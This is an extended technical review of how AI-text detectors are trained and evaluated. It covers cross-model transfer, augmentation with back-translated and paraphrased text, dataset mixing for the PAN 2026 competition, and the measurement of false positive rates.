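- **Subject.** Detectors trained on scientific abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news by the same model. Those trained on reviews or on questions and answers transferred to news much better.

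To explain the losses, they measured 80 features of the writing. For each feature, they took the difference between human and machine text in the training data and subtracted the same difference in the test data. Suppose past-tense verbs make up 5% of human words and 2% of machine words in training, but 3% of both in the test. The difference shrinks from 3 points to 0, so a detector that relied on the past tense can no longer use it to tell human from machine text.

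The two quantities are only loosely related. For DeBERTa, a shift in past-tense use had the strongest correlation with accuracy on a different model, at 0.416, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. For a detector built on a multilingual RoBERTa, the strongest correlation was with the frequency of "it", at 0.385. A single feature reached a correlation above 0.7 in some combinations of model and subject, but picking the best of 80 features makes high values more likely by chance. When Xia and colleagues corrected for this, no feature remained significant for changes of subject, which caused the largest losses.

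The human source texts for back-translation and GPT-2 continuations need to match the kind of text the detector will check. Abstracts are free and plentiful, but they use the passive voice much more than other prose does, and Xia and colleagues suspect that this makes them a poor source.

### From ChatGPT to small open models

Baidya and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from a large commercial model to small open ones. They applied detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers to 200 answers per collection from each of five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. RoBERTa reached an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993 on all five when the questions came from the collection it had trained on. DeBERTa scored between 0.499 and 0.607 on questions from the other collection, whichever model had answered them. As in Xia and colleagues' experiment, changing the subject hurt detection more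 than changing the generator.

The hardest model to detect was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. On the unfamiliar questions, RoBERTa's AUROC for its text fell to 0.858. Llama-2-13B, almost nine times its size, was the easiest to detect. So a small model doesn't have to write like GPT-2. Unlike GPT-2, Qwen was trained on instructions and conversations, and it takes no more compute to run.

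Baidya and colleagues expected the models whose text was most unlike ChatGPT's to cause the largest losses, and measured the distance between the texts inside DeBERTa. The correlations were in the opposite direction, and Qwen, whose text was closest to ChatGPT's, caused the largest losses. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, so the result is a reason to distrust such distances when choosing training text, but it supports little more than that.

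### The newest commercial models

Results on the latest models range from near-perfect to useless. In *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), a detector trained on text from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA identified all the Claude texts in a test of 11,658 samples and wrongly flagged 3.07% of the human texts. The human test texts all came from one collection of web pages, so the detector may have relied partly on features of that collection to tell them apart from Claude's.

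*Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) reports far worse results for established detectors on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Two trained detectors, DeTeCtive and SeqXGPT, scored below 62% accuracy on all three. The paper's own method reached 89.5% on Claude and 92.3% on Gemini but only 68.9% on GPT-5. It wrongly flagged 0.66% of human texts, so if half the test texts were human-written, it detected only about 38% of the GPT-5 texts.

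A detector with a low miss rate can still flag most human writing, and a test without human text won't reveal this. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* tests two detectors trained on different competitions' data. The first missed nearly a quarter of GPT-5.2's text but just 0.43% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The second did far better on GPT-5.2 but missed 18.40% of Gemini 3 Pro's text. The paper's error analysis shows that the second detector also flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) in its own competition's test set. It relied heavily on the number of paragraphs and treated a single paragraph as a sign of machine writing.

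Detecting text from an unseen model is much easier when the training data include recent related models. Huang and colleagues trained detectors on text from fourteen models and tested each on text from a fifteenth, which was Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, o4-mini or GPT-5.1. The detectors still performed well. A version that read the LaTeX source of papers performed worse, and the researchers think it had learned markup habits that differ between models.

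A detector trained on one model's text may work poorly on text from another model, even when the same company made both. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, trained a separate detector on essays from each of several OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, all written for two questions from an American graduate admissions test. The GPT-5 and o4-mini detectors transferred to each other but poorly to the other models, and training on all the models together fixed this. GPT-3 was a good substitute for GPT-4 in 2023, but a detector builder can't assume that every new model will have an earlier one that can stand in for it.

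### What GPT-2 can still contribute

Detectors trained only on GPT-2 text perform erratically on text by later models. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests, the large version of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector had an average AUROC of 0.81 on text by Claude 3 and 0.54 on text by GPT-4. *DetectAnyLLM* reports 0.30 for what appears to be the same detector on text that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote from scratch. A detector that scores 0.30 has learned real differences, but it tends to rate AI text as more human than human text. It treats fluent, regular prose as human because GPT-2 seldom wrote any.

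Adding GPT-2 text to a training mixture can still widen the range of artefacts a detector recognises, and experiments by Pu, Cheng and colleagues and by El Attar and colleagues suggest that this range has some value. The mixture also needs text from models that follow instructions. Qwen2.5-1.5B and similar models can generate that text with about as little compute as GPT-2, so they are a better starting point.

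GPT-2 is more useful today for measuring text than for writing it. Baidya and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 to score ChatGPT and human answers to the same questions. Median perplexity was 11.4 for ChatGPT and 44.3 for humans, so ChatGPT's wording was much more predictable to GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 separated the two classes slightly less well than the smallest. Hao's detectors used only GPT-2's perplexity scores for whole essays and their sentences, and each did very well on essays from the model it was trained to detect, including GPT-5.

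## Multilingual detectors trained on rewritten machine text

Dataset builders can also back-translate or paraphrase machine-written text and keep the machine label. They do this to prepare a detector for reworded machine text, which is usually harder to recognise than the original.

Rewriting machine text leaves its machine label correct however much the wording changes, because machines produced both versions. If the text comes back unchanged, it is a harmless duplicate with the right label. Back-translating human text, however, can return ordinary human prose with a machine label.

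### A detector for 44 languages

Macko, Moro and Srba (2025), in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, used this method on a large scale. They combined three collections:

| Training data | Human texts | Machine texts | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 290,618 | 290,618 | 40 |
| News articles | 136,577 | 143,527 | 22 |
| Rewritten machine news articles | 0 | 120,090 | 3 |

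Some of the rewritten articles are back-translations by M2M-100, one of the translation models used to build CoAT. The rest are ChatGPT paraphrases and texts in which a program changed some words. If each method produced a third of the rewritten articles, back-translations made up about 7% of the machine class.

The rewritten articles left the classes unbalanced, with about 554,000 machine texts and 427,000 human ones, so Macko and colleagues oversampled the human class. They had also added new human posts and articles, some in languages that the original collections lacked.

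They fine-tuned the multilingual encoder mDeBERTa and four language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was another mDeBERTa, trained on the posts and articles without the rewritten texts or the extra human ones. Two test sets resembled the training data, and two came from outside it. The outside sets were SemEval, a 2024 competition set in four languages, and MIX, a pool of about 200,000 texts from 18 older datasets in seven languages. MIX draws on *SynSciPass*, RuATD and a GPT-2 dataset, so it should contain both back-translated and GPT-2 text.

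The table gives AUROC, except in the last column, which gives the share of MIX's machine texts that each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | News | Posts | SemEval | MIX | Caught on MIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, baseline | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.831 | 0.550 | 0% |
| mDeBERTa, new data | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 5% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.650 | 0% |
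| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.759 | 31% |
| Yi-1.5, 6 billion | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.991 | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.890 | 52% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 21%" is a relative increase on MIX, where AUROC rose 11.7 points, from 0.550 to a still poor 0.667. The choice of model mattered more, with Gemma scoring 22 points higher than mDeBERTa on the same training data.

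The zeros in the last column mean that no threshold brought the false positive rate down to 5%. This happens when more than 5% of the human texts share the detector's highest score, which can occur even with a respectable AUROC, as with Yi.

The paper also reports fewer false positives, but only on the outside data. Macko and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the test data, giving each detector the single threshold that worked best across all four test sets. At those thresholds, mDeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 40.2% to 29.6% on MIX and from 37.5% to 13.3% on SemEval. It rose slightly on familiar news, from 1.8% to 2.2%, and on familiar posts, from 3.0% to 4.3%. On SemEval the detector also missed 25.6% of machine text, up from 7.6%, so much of the improvement there came from flagging less text overall, both human and machine.

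Detection performance dropped most in languages with few training posts. AUROC on social media posts fell from 0.869 to 0.773 in Scottish Gaelic and from 0.919 to 0.838 in Irish. The outside tests cover at most seven languages, so it's unclear from them whether detection improved in the others.

### How much of the gain came from back-translation

The 2025 results don't settle this, because the new training data differed from the baseline's in several ways at once. It included rewritten texts, new human texts and repeated human examples, and Macko and colleagues didn't train a version with only one of these changes. They also chose which version of each detector to keep by testing on 2,000 texts from the same pool as MIX. If they didn't do the same for the baseline, that would explain part of its lower performance.

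An earlier experiment by much the same team does separate the effects. In *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection*, Macko, Moro and colleagues (2024) retrained five multilingual detectors on news, using equal numbers of unaltered and altered machine texts. They oversampled the human class for both these and the retrained comparison detectors, so rebalancing can't explain the differences. They left out rewritten human text because it was unclear whether to label it human or machine.

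They tested the detectors on nine sets, one unaltered and eight with a different alteration each. The table shows four of the nine and the average over all of them, as relative changes in AUROC:

| Added machine text | Unaltered | Back-translated, same system | Back-translated, other system | ChatGPT paraphrases | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translated | −1.07% | +3.56% | +1.89% | +0.01% | −0.58% |
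| ChatGPT paraphrases | −0.64% | −0.57% | +1.70% | +3.67% | −0.17% |
| All kinds of alteration | −2.54% | −1.02% | −0.87% | −0.97% | +2.78% |

Back-translation gives the worst average of any single kind of added text, and using all kinds together gives the best. But the detectors trained on all kinds gained 14% to 16% on the two of nine test sets that consist of texts with unusual characters, and lost 0.8% on average on the other seven. The researchers point out that software can find such characters before the text reaches a detector, and then this advantage disappears.

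On average across the four sets in the table, detectors gained 1.1% from training on back-translations and 1.0% from ChatGPT paraphrases, but lost 1.4% from the full mixture. The mixture did worse even on back-translated text, which it included. Several kinds of alteration shared the same quota, so the mixture presumably had too few back-translations to teach the detectors much.

Training on back-translated text slightly improves detection of back-translated text, including text from another translation system, but lowers performance on ordinary text by about 1%. It probably contributed little to the 2025 gain, though this is uncertain because the 2024 tests used the same kind of news as the training data and MIX did not.

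In *mdok of KInIT*, Macko (2025) then improved a detector without translation or paraphrasing, by altering only the characters in a small part of the training texts. AUROC on the 2,000 texts from the MIX pool rose from 0.648 to 0.700 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The true gain is probably smaller, because Macko had used the same texts to choose which version to keep. The approach still ranked first in both parts of a 2025 competition on AI-text detection, according to *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026).

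### How much paraphrased text to add

Zhao and colleagues, whose detector recovered once its training data included paraphrases, also varied how many they added. They used DIPPER to paraphrase the polished, rewritten and continued texts but not the human ones. These are the accuracies on the GPT-4o news test that included such paraphrases:

| Paraphrases added, as a share of the maximum | Accuracy |
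|---|---|
| 0% | 77.0% |
| 25% | 90.8% |
| 50% | 93.5% |
| 75% | 94.0% |
| 100% | 94.8% |

The first quarter brought more than three quarters of the gain. The scores understate the effect because some of the test texts were unaltered. They are consistent with a test of 359 unaltered and 270 paraphrased texts. If that was the makeup of the test, accuracy on the paraphrased texts alone rose from 49% to 90%.

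The tradeoff was worthwhile for some kinds of text but not others. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after Zhao and colleagues added the full amount. The last column gives accuracy on text reworded by GPT-5.1.

| Text and generator | Unaltered texts | With DIPPER paraphrases | Reworded by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, GPT-4o | 98.1 → 98.6 | 77.0 → 94.8 | 62.1 → 86.9 |
| News, Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 → 96.9 | 67.9 → 94.9 | 49.0 → 81.3 |
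| Stories, GPT-4o | 96.7 → 94.2 | 87.1 → 93.3 | 63.2 → 65.2 |
| Stories, Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.7 → 98.9 | 88.7 → 96.7 | 74.4 → 81.9 |
| Paper introductions, GPT-4o | 72.9 → 60.8 | 56.7 → 61.6 | 75.4 → 63.3 |
| Paper introductions, Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 → 85.9 | 59.3 → 84.8 | 50.3 → 72.9 |

The extra text barely lowered accuracy on news. On GPT-4o's paper introductions, already the detector's weakest kind of text, it lowered accuracy by 12 points on both unaltered text and the GPT-5.1 rewordings. A 12-point drop is about 24 texts in a test of about 200, which is more than chance in the choice of texts would normally produce. One bad training run might explain some of the drop, though, because accuracy on unaltered text recovered to 71.9% when Zhao and colleagues added a further batch that DIPPER had paraphrased twice.

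On news and stories, that extra batch lowered accuracy on both unaltered and paraphrased texts, usually by one to two points. Someone building a detector with limited time could reasonably stop at one paraphrase for every two machine texts, then check accuracy on unaltered text before adding more.

### When labelled text is scarce

With only a few dozen labelled examples, rewritten text can help on unaltered text too. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained RoBERTa on 32 to 256 English examples while a small language model continually produced reworded versions of them. Averaging the accuracies they report on unaltered text from four benchmarks gives:

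| Labelled examples | RoBERTa alone | With rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3% | 90.9% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 93.1% |
| 128 | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| 256 | 94.9% | 96.4% |

The advantage shrinks from 8.6 points to 1.4 as the amount of labelled text grows, so it is weak evidence about detectors trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. Across all training-set sizes, the system had an average F1 of 93.7, which was 4.95 points above the best of eight rivals. It missed about 10% of reworded machine texts, 3.66 points less than the best rival in each setting.

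Training on rewritten text alone doesn't explain these results. Two other detectors trained against altered text, RADAR and GREATER, averaged 85.4% and 87.2% on unaltered text, below the 88.4% of plain RoBERTa. Duan and colleagues added a penalty that pulls together the detector's internal representations of a text and its rewritten version if both are machine-written, and pushes them apart if a person wrote the original.

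The second case arises because they also rewrote the human examples and labelled the results machine-written, which can again introduce label noise. To limit this, they multiplied the penalty on every rewritten text by a weight, α. A rewritten human text that is indistinguishable from its original then counts as only α of an example, so the formula for near-copies gives *p* = α / (1 + α), which is 50% at α = 1 and 33% at α = 0.5.

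### Which alterations carry over

Detector builders can't anticipate every way someone might alter a text, so it matters whether training on one kind of alteration helps with others. In *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested this with machine text from four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They trained each RoBERTa detector on one kind of text and measured its F1 on four kinds of altered text. For each detector trained on altered text, the table compares its F1 on the three kinds it wasn't trained on with that of a detector trained on unaltered text.

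| Trained on | F1 on the same kind | F1 on the three other kinds | F1 on those three after training on unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from prompts designed to imitate human style | 97.2 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| Paraphrased text | 98.3 | 87.3 | 83.0 |
| Text with spelling and word errors | 98.7 | 90.0 | 93.2 |
| Text mixed from several sources | 93.6 | 93.6 | 85.0 |

Detectors trained on mixed text did best on other kinds of text. Mixed text was either sentences from several models or machine text with about a quarter replaced by human writing. Detectors trained on text with errors did worst on other kinds, worse than detectors trained on unaltered text. Training on paraphrased text, which here includes back-translations by Google Translate, raised scores on other kinds by 4.3 points. The gain on paraphrased text itself was also modest, because the detector trained on unaltered text already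 scored 94.9 there.

The labelling errors in this benchmark, described earlier, may have reached these experiments too, which would make the comparison between rows less reliable.

*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3.46 million texts in eight languages, with machine text from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. Fine-tuned mDeBERTa and XLM-R had an F1 of almost 100% on familiar text and at least 96% on languages absent from training, but only 73% and 77%, respectively, on paraphrased text. Back-translation lowered scores least of the eight alterations tested, so other kinds of rewriting probably deserve more attention from detector builders.

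### The missing half of the training data

A detector can learn a shortcut even when its training labels are correct. In the 2024 experiment by Macko and colleagues and in Zhao and colleagues' training data, every rewritten text belongs to a machine or AI-assisted class, and no text in the human class has been through the rewriting software. The detector can therefore learn that traces of a translator or of DIPPER mean "machine" without learning anything about the generator that wrote the original. Zhao and colleagues found evidence of such traces, since DIPPER's output formed its own clusters inside their detector. The gains on GPT-5.1's rewordings of news show that the detector also learned something more general.

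Text that a person writes and software then translates would carry the same traces. Neither study tested such texts under a human label, so their false positive rates don't cover them. The 2024 *DetectRL* experiments suggest a real risk of false positives, since paraphrasing the human texts and keeping the human label lowered the average AUROC of four trained detectors from 0.994 to 0.870.

Adding rewritten human text to the human class would remove the shortcut, but a detector's builder might not want to label that text human. *DetectRL-X* avoids that choice with a third class for human text that a model has revised. mDeBERTa's F1 on paraphrased text was 73% with two classes and 85% with three, even though three classes are harder to tell apart. XLM-R's F1 stayed at 77%, so the benefit may depend on the encoder.

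## PAN 2026: choosing which synthetic datasets to mix

Research groups have published dozens of collections of machine-written text, so detector builders can train on these as well as on text they generate themselves. Adding more text does not always help. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, leaving one family of models out of the training mixture raised accuracy on news articles written by GPT-4. Shantanu Thorat had to decide which collections to include when preparing a detector for a 2026 competition run by PAN, a workshop series on writing style and text forensics. Thorat considered four outside collections, used two, and came second.

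### The competition

Entrants in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* had to label essays, news articles and fiction as human-written or machine-written. The organisers had told the language models to imitate a particular human author. They also warned that the hidden test texts would include surprises, such as new models or unfamiliar ways of disguising machine text. Entrants received the previous year's training data but faced new test texts (PAN, 2025). *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe et al., 2026) describes a "builder–breaker" contest with a partner workshop, ELOQUENT, whose participants try to write text that PAN's detectors miss.

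A detector gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.5 means machine-written, and exactly 0.5 counts as no answer. The final ranking averages five measures:

- AUROC;
- F1;
- C@1, which is accuracy with unanswered texts credited at the detector's average rate;
- 1 minus the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the true label (0 or 1);
- F0.5u, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall.

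### One-shot text and its limits

Thorat already had the *DACTYL* dataset (Thorat and Caines, 2025), built from one-shot and few-shot generations, in which the prompt includes one or more human texts as examples. Thorat and Caines expected such text to be more human-like than text prompted by an instruction alone, and many existing detectors did struggle with it.

For the competition, Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, added about 74,000 machine texts by eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 398,000 human texts. For machine-written blogs and articles, a small model was given the human original and generated a prompt that could have led to it. For economics abstracts, the generator received one paper's abstract as a style example and another paper's title as the subject.

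All of this text came from one-shot prompts, and Thorat worried that a detector would learn artefacts specific to the collection. The concern was reasonable because BERT-tiny, an encoder with about 4 million parameters, had reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the original DACTYL test set, and a network that small probably relies on superficial cues.

### Four candidates

Thorat looked for collections made in other ways:

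- the English half of *LLMTrace*, which Tolstykh and colleagues built with many kinds of prompt, pairing each machine text with a human text on the same theme;
- MAGA-Bench, whose generators worked under varied instructions, such as playing a role;
- DetectRL, the benchmark by Wu, Zhan and colleagues, which includes texts that several models wrote together;
- Personagen, in which models write as an assigned persona.

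Personagen has no human texts, so Thorat paired it with posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, all from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

To compare the collections, Thorat trained a separate BERT-tiny classifier on a sample of each and tested each classifier on all five. The middle column below shows each classifier's average AUROC on the four collections it was not trained on.

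| Training collection | AUROC on its own test set | Average AUROC on the other four | Used in the final mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTrace | 0.963 | 0.905 | Yes |
| DACTYL, both versions | 0.942 | 0.892 | Yes |
| MAGA-Bench | 0.991 | 0.871 | Yes |
| Personagen and Stack Exchange | 1.000 | 0.790 | No |
| DetectRL | 0.984 | 0.762 | No |

A high score on a collection's own test set did not show that the collection was good training text. The classifier trained on Personagen and Stack Exchange scored almost perfectly on its own test set, probably because the collection's human and machine texts came from different sources and a detector could learn to tell the sources apart. DetectRL, the weakest of the five, also has wrong labels in one of its ready-made sets, although Thorat's results don't link its poor performance to them.

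### Filtering by vote

In Thorat's "Bayesian data mixing", the Bayesian part is a filter that keeps or removes individual texts in the three chosen collections. Thorat did not search for the best proportions of each collection, as the paper's title might suggest.

An ordinary network stores each weight as a single number. A Bayesian layer stores a range of plausible values and draws new ones every time it scores a text. Thorat gave each BERT-tiny classifier a Bayesian final layer and had it score every text five times. The mean of the five scores is the verdict, and their standard deviation measures the classifier's uncertainty. Thorat then ranked that uncertainty against the classifier's usual uncertainty on test text from its own collection. The rank, as a percentile, determines the vote:

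| Uncertainty percentile | Verdict matches the label | Verdict contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 5 to 50 | Keep | Reject |
| 50 to 95 | Keep | Keep |
| Above 95 | Abstain | Abstain |

A text that a classifier gets wrong with low confidence is probably a hard example, which is useful for training, while one it gets wrong with fairly high confidence may be corrupted or mislabeled. A text stays if at least three of the five classifiers vote to keep it and no more than one votes to reject it.

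This filter would catch many near-copies of human text labelled as machine-written, since several classifiers would label them human with high confidence. It would also catch machine text that imitates human writing very well. The machine share fell slightly in all three collections, by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The filter removed about 188,000 of 1.36 million texts. Only 2% of the removed texts had three votes to keep and two to reject. The rest had fewer than three votes to keep, which can happen through abstentions alone, so the filter may have removed some texts just because they were unusual.

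The proportions of the final mix followed from the sizes of the collections. DACTYL supplied 62% of the 1.17 million texts, MAGA-Bench 25% and LLMTrace 13%. Based on the machine shares that Thorat reports, about 84% of the human texts came from DACTYL, while about 55% of the machine texts came from MAGA-Bench. A detector could therefore lower its training penalty by learning to tell those two collections apart, the same kind of shortcut that made Personagen and Stack Exchange so easy.

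### Training on pairs

Thorat fine-tuned two large encoders, DeBERTa-V3 and ModernBERT, to maximize two-way partial AUROC instead of minimizing the usual penalty on each text. Training directly for AUROC uses pairs of one machine and one human text, and penalizes the detector when the machine text doesn't score clearly higher. The two-way partial version concentrates on the hardest pairs, machine texts with low scores and human texts with high ones, because these determine how many machine texts a detector catches at a low false positive rate.

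The evidence for this objective comes from the earlier dataset. Thorat and Caines tested detectors on student essays from outside DACTYL. At its lowest false positive rate, 91.41%, the best detector trained in the usual way caught 85.72% of the machine-written essays. The best detector trained on pairs caught 84.16% at its lowest false positive rate, 0.66%.

The objective has two drawbacks. Mislabelled texts are often among the hardest, so they get extra weight, which is why Thorat filtered the data first. The penalty also depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does nothing to make 0.5 a sensible threshold.

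### What the scores hide

The second drawback showed up in the results. The first two number columns below are from Thorat's tables. The last two can be calculated from F1 and F0.5u if no system gave a score of exactly 0.5, because these measures weight precision and recall differently and so determine both. A baseline that flagged every text had an accuracy of 74.9%, so 74.9% of the test set was machine-written.

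| System | AUROC | Mean of the five measures | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.989 | 0.975 | 97% | about 5% |
| ModernBERT with recalibrated scores (second place) | 0.993 | 0.974 | 98% | about 10% |
| Macko's mdok, the 2025 winner, as a baseline | 0.995 | 0.968 | 93% | under 1% |
| ModernBERT | 0.994 | 0.960 | 99% | about 20% |
| DeBERTa | 0.989 | 0.882 | 73% | under 1% |

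All five rank texts almost perfectly. At a threshold of 0.5, ModernBERT flagged one human text in five, while DeBERTa flagged hardly any but missed more than a quarter of the machine texts. Recalibrating ModernBERT's scores with 25,938 texts from thirteen collections roughly halved its false positives, but the mean score on ELOQUENT's test set fell from 0.920 to 0.911. Thorat did not recalibrate DeBERTa's scores because they looked good on the calibration texts.

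The ranking also puts the second-placed system above mdok, although a university would choose mdok because the second-placed system flagged at least ten times as many human texts.

Thorat did not train either large encoder on a single collection or on the unfiltered mix, so it is unknown how much the mixing contributed. The nearest evidence comes from DetectRL, which neither encoder trained on. The encoders reached AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.947 on it, while BERT-tiny classifiers trained on just one of the three chosen collections reached 0.773 to 0.855. But DeBERTa has about 100 times as many parameters as BERT-tiny, and that alone could explain much of the difference.

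### Generic text teaches the wrong lesson

Variety of prompts may matter more than variety of collections. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026), in *TSM-Bench*, compared generic machine text, such as GPT-4o's response to a request to write a Wikipedia article about a subject, with text from tasks that Wikipedia editors actually give to models. These include writing a paragraph from supplied sources, summarising an article and making a biased sentence neutral. They fine-tuned the encoder mDeBERTa on one kind of text at a time and tested it on the others. These are the accuracies for English, where half the test texts are human-written:

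| Trained on | Editing tasks | Generic Wikipedia | Generic news | Generic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tasks | 90.7% | 92.8% | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| Generic Wikipedia | 50.2% | 100.0% | 79.7% | 61.0% |
| Generic news | 68.2% | 81.5% | 100.0% | 72.8% |
| Generic reviews | 73.3% | 72.3% | 88.0% | 99.3% |

The detector trained on generic Wikipedia articles classified them perfectly but performed at chance on the editing tasks, although both concern Wikipedia. Quaremba and colleagues then measured how much each token affected each detector's score. The generic detector relied heavily on "==" and "#", which mark section headings. These marks don't indicate who wrote the sentences, and they are missing when someone pastes in a single paragraph. The detector trained on editing tasks gave more weight to ordinary words.

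Training on task-specific text was not always better. In Portuguese, the detector trained on generic Wikipedia text scored 99.3% on news, while the one trained on editing tasks scored 75.8%.

One of the tasks is close to prompted generation because the model continues a paragraph that a person began. A detector trained on GPT-4o's English continuations was 92.0% accurate on other continuations and between 49.8% and 50.2% accurate on the remaining three tasks. The continuations kept their human openings, unlike Rosati's GPT-2 passages, so the detector may have learned to spot the mixture of human and machine text. Even so, a builder who makes all the machine text by continuation has little reason to expect the detector to recognise a summary. A detector trained on summaries did better on other tasks, with 82.9% accuracy on new paragraphs and 73.6% on continuations.

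*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports an extreme form of this failure. For a separate task on models' reasoning, the team designed features that separated the classes by more than 1.5 standard deviations in training, but the features specific to one generator never appeared in text from outside the training domain. For the detection task, the team kept only 44 measurements that work on any text, such as vocabulary richness. That detector came seventh with an AUROC of 0.891, so avoiding shortcuts did not make up for a weaker model.

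### Holding out Claude and Gemini

When Qing and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on Chinese text from seven of the nine models in C-ReD, they kept Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash out of training. Before fine-tuning, the base version's AUROC averaged 0.46 on Claude's text and 0.61 on Gemini's. Afterwards it scored as follows:

| Kind of text | Average of the seven training models | Claude 3.5 Haiku, unseen | Gemini 2.5 Flash, unseen |
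|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Answers to questions | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.949 |
| News | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| Academic writing | 0.937 | 0.972 | 0.908 |
| School essays | 0.911 | 0.977 | 0.857 |

Claude's text was easier to detect than the average training model's in four of the five rows, while Gemini's was harder in all five. If only Claude had been held out, the detector would have seemed to work as well on new models as on the ones it was trained on.

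Here too, the subject of the text mattered more than the model that generated it. The same network, trained only on GPT-4o's film reviews, had an AUROC of 1.000 on reviews and 0.583 on GPT-4o's news. When trained on news instead, it scored 0.984 on reviews.

### A test for any batch of synthetic text

These failures suggest a test for any new batch of text, whether it comes from a translator, GPT-2 or a current chatbot.

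The first step is to match the machine texts to human ones in length, subject and formatting. Ozaman's added Kazakh text was too short, and the detector then flagged far more short human excerpts. Glazkova and Glazkov's worst run added computer-science abstracts, possibly without any human ones to balance them. TSM-Bench adds heading marks to these mismatches, and they are easy to remove. Tolstykh and colleagues strip them, and Qing and colleagues turn every text into a single plain paragraph. A small classifier given only the word count, the number of formatting marks and the name of the source can check the match. If it scores well above 0.5, the batch still contains a shortcut.

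The next step is to compare each back-translation or paraphrase with its original and remove near-copies from the training texts only. Rosati also filtered the test texts, so the test covered only heavily altered passages. Thorat's voting filter can replace this comparison when the originals are missing.

The next step is to train one detector on the enlarged data and another on the old data with oversampling alone, and to repeat both with several random seeds. Thorat did not make this comparison, and Glazkova and Glazkov did not repeat their runs. The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose F1 has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across runs, an invented figure. The difference between two averages of *n* runs then has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/*n*). Back-translation lowered Glazkova and Glazkov's F1 by 0.28 points on average, and it would take about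 ten runs of each detector for a loss of that size to exceed two standard errors.

A good test of both detectors would use generators that neither has trained on. It would hold out complete families, because related models left in the training data can hide a weakness, as two GPT-2 models probably did in *SynSciPass*. It would also hold out more than one family, given the gap between Claude and Gemini. Changing the prompt, the model and the kind of text one at a time, as Xia and colleagues did, would show which change makes detection worse. The editing tasks in TSM-Bench are a reason to include the prompt.

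Finally, developers should fix the threshold before looking at the test results, using human texts from the field where the detector will work, and report the false positive rate on other human texts from that field. A detector can have a respectable F1 while flagging nearly all human texts, as happened in Rosati's Scielo test. The human sample also has to be large enough to estimate the false positive rate. A detector with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of producing no false positives on 300 human texts, so even a clean result on 300 texts is only just enough to put the rate below 1%.
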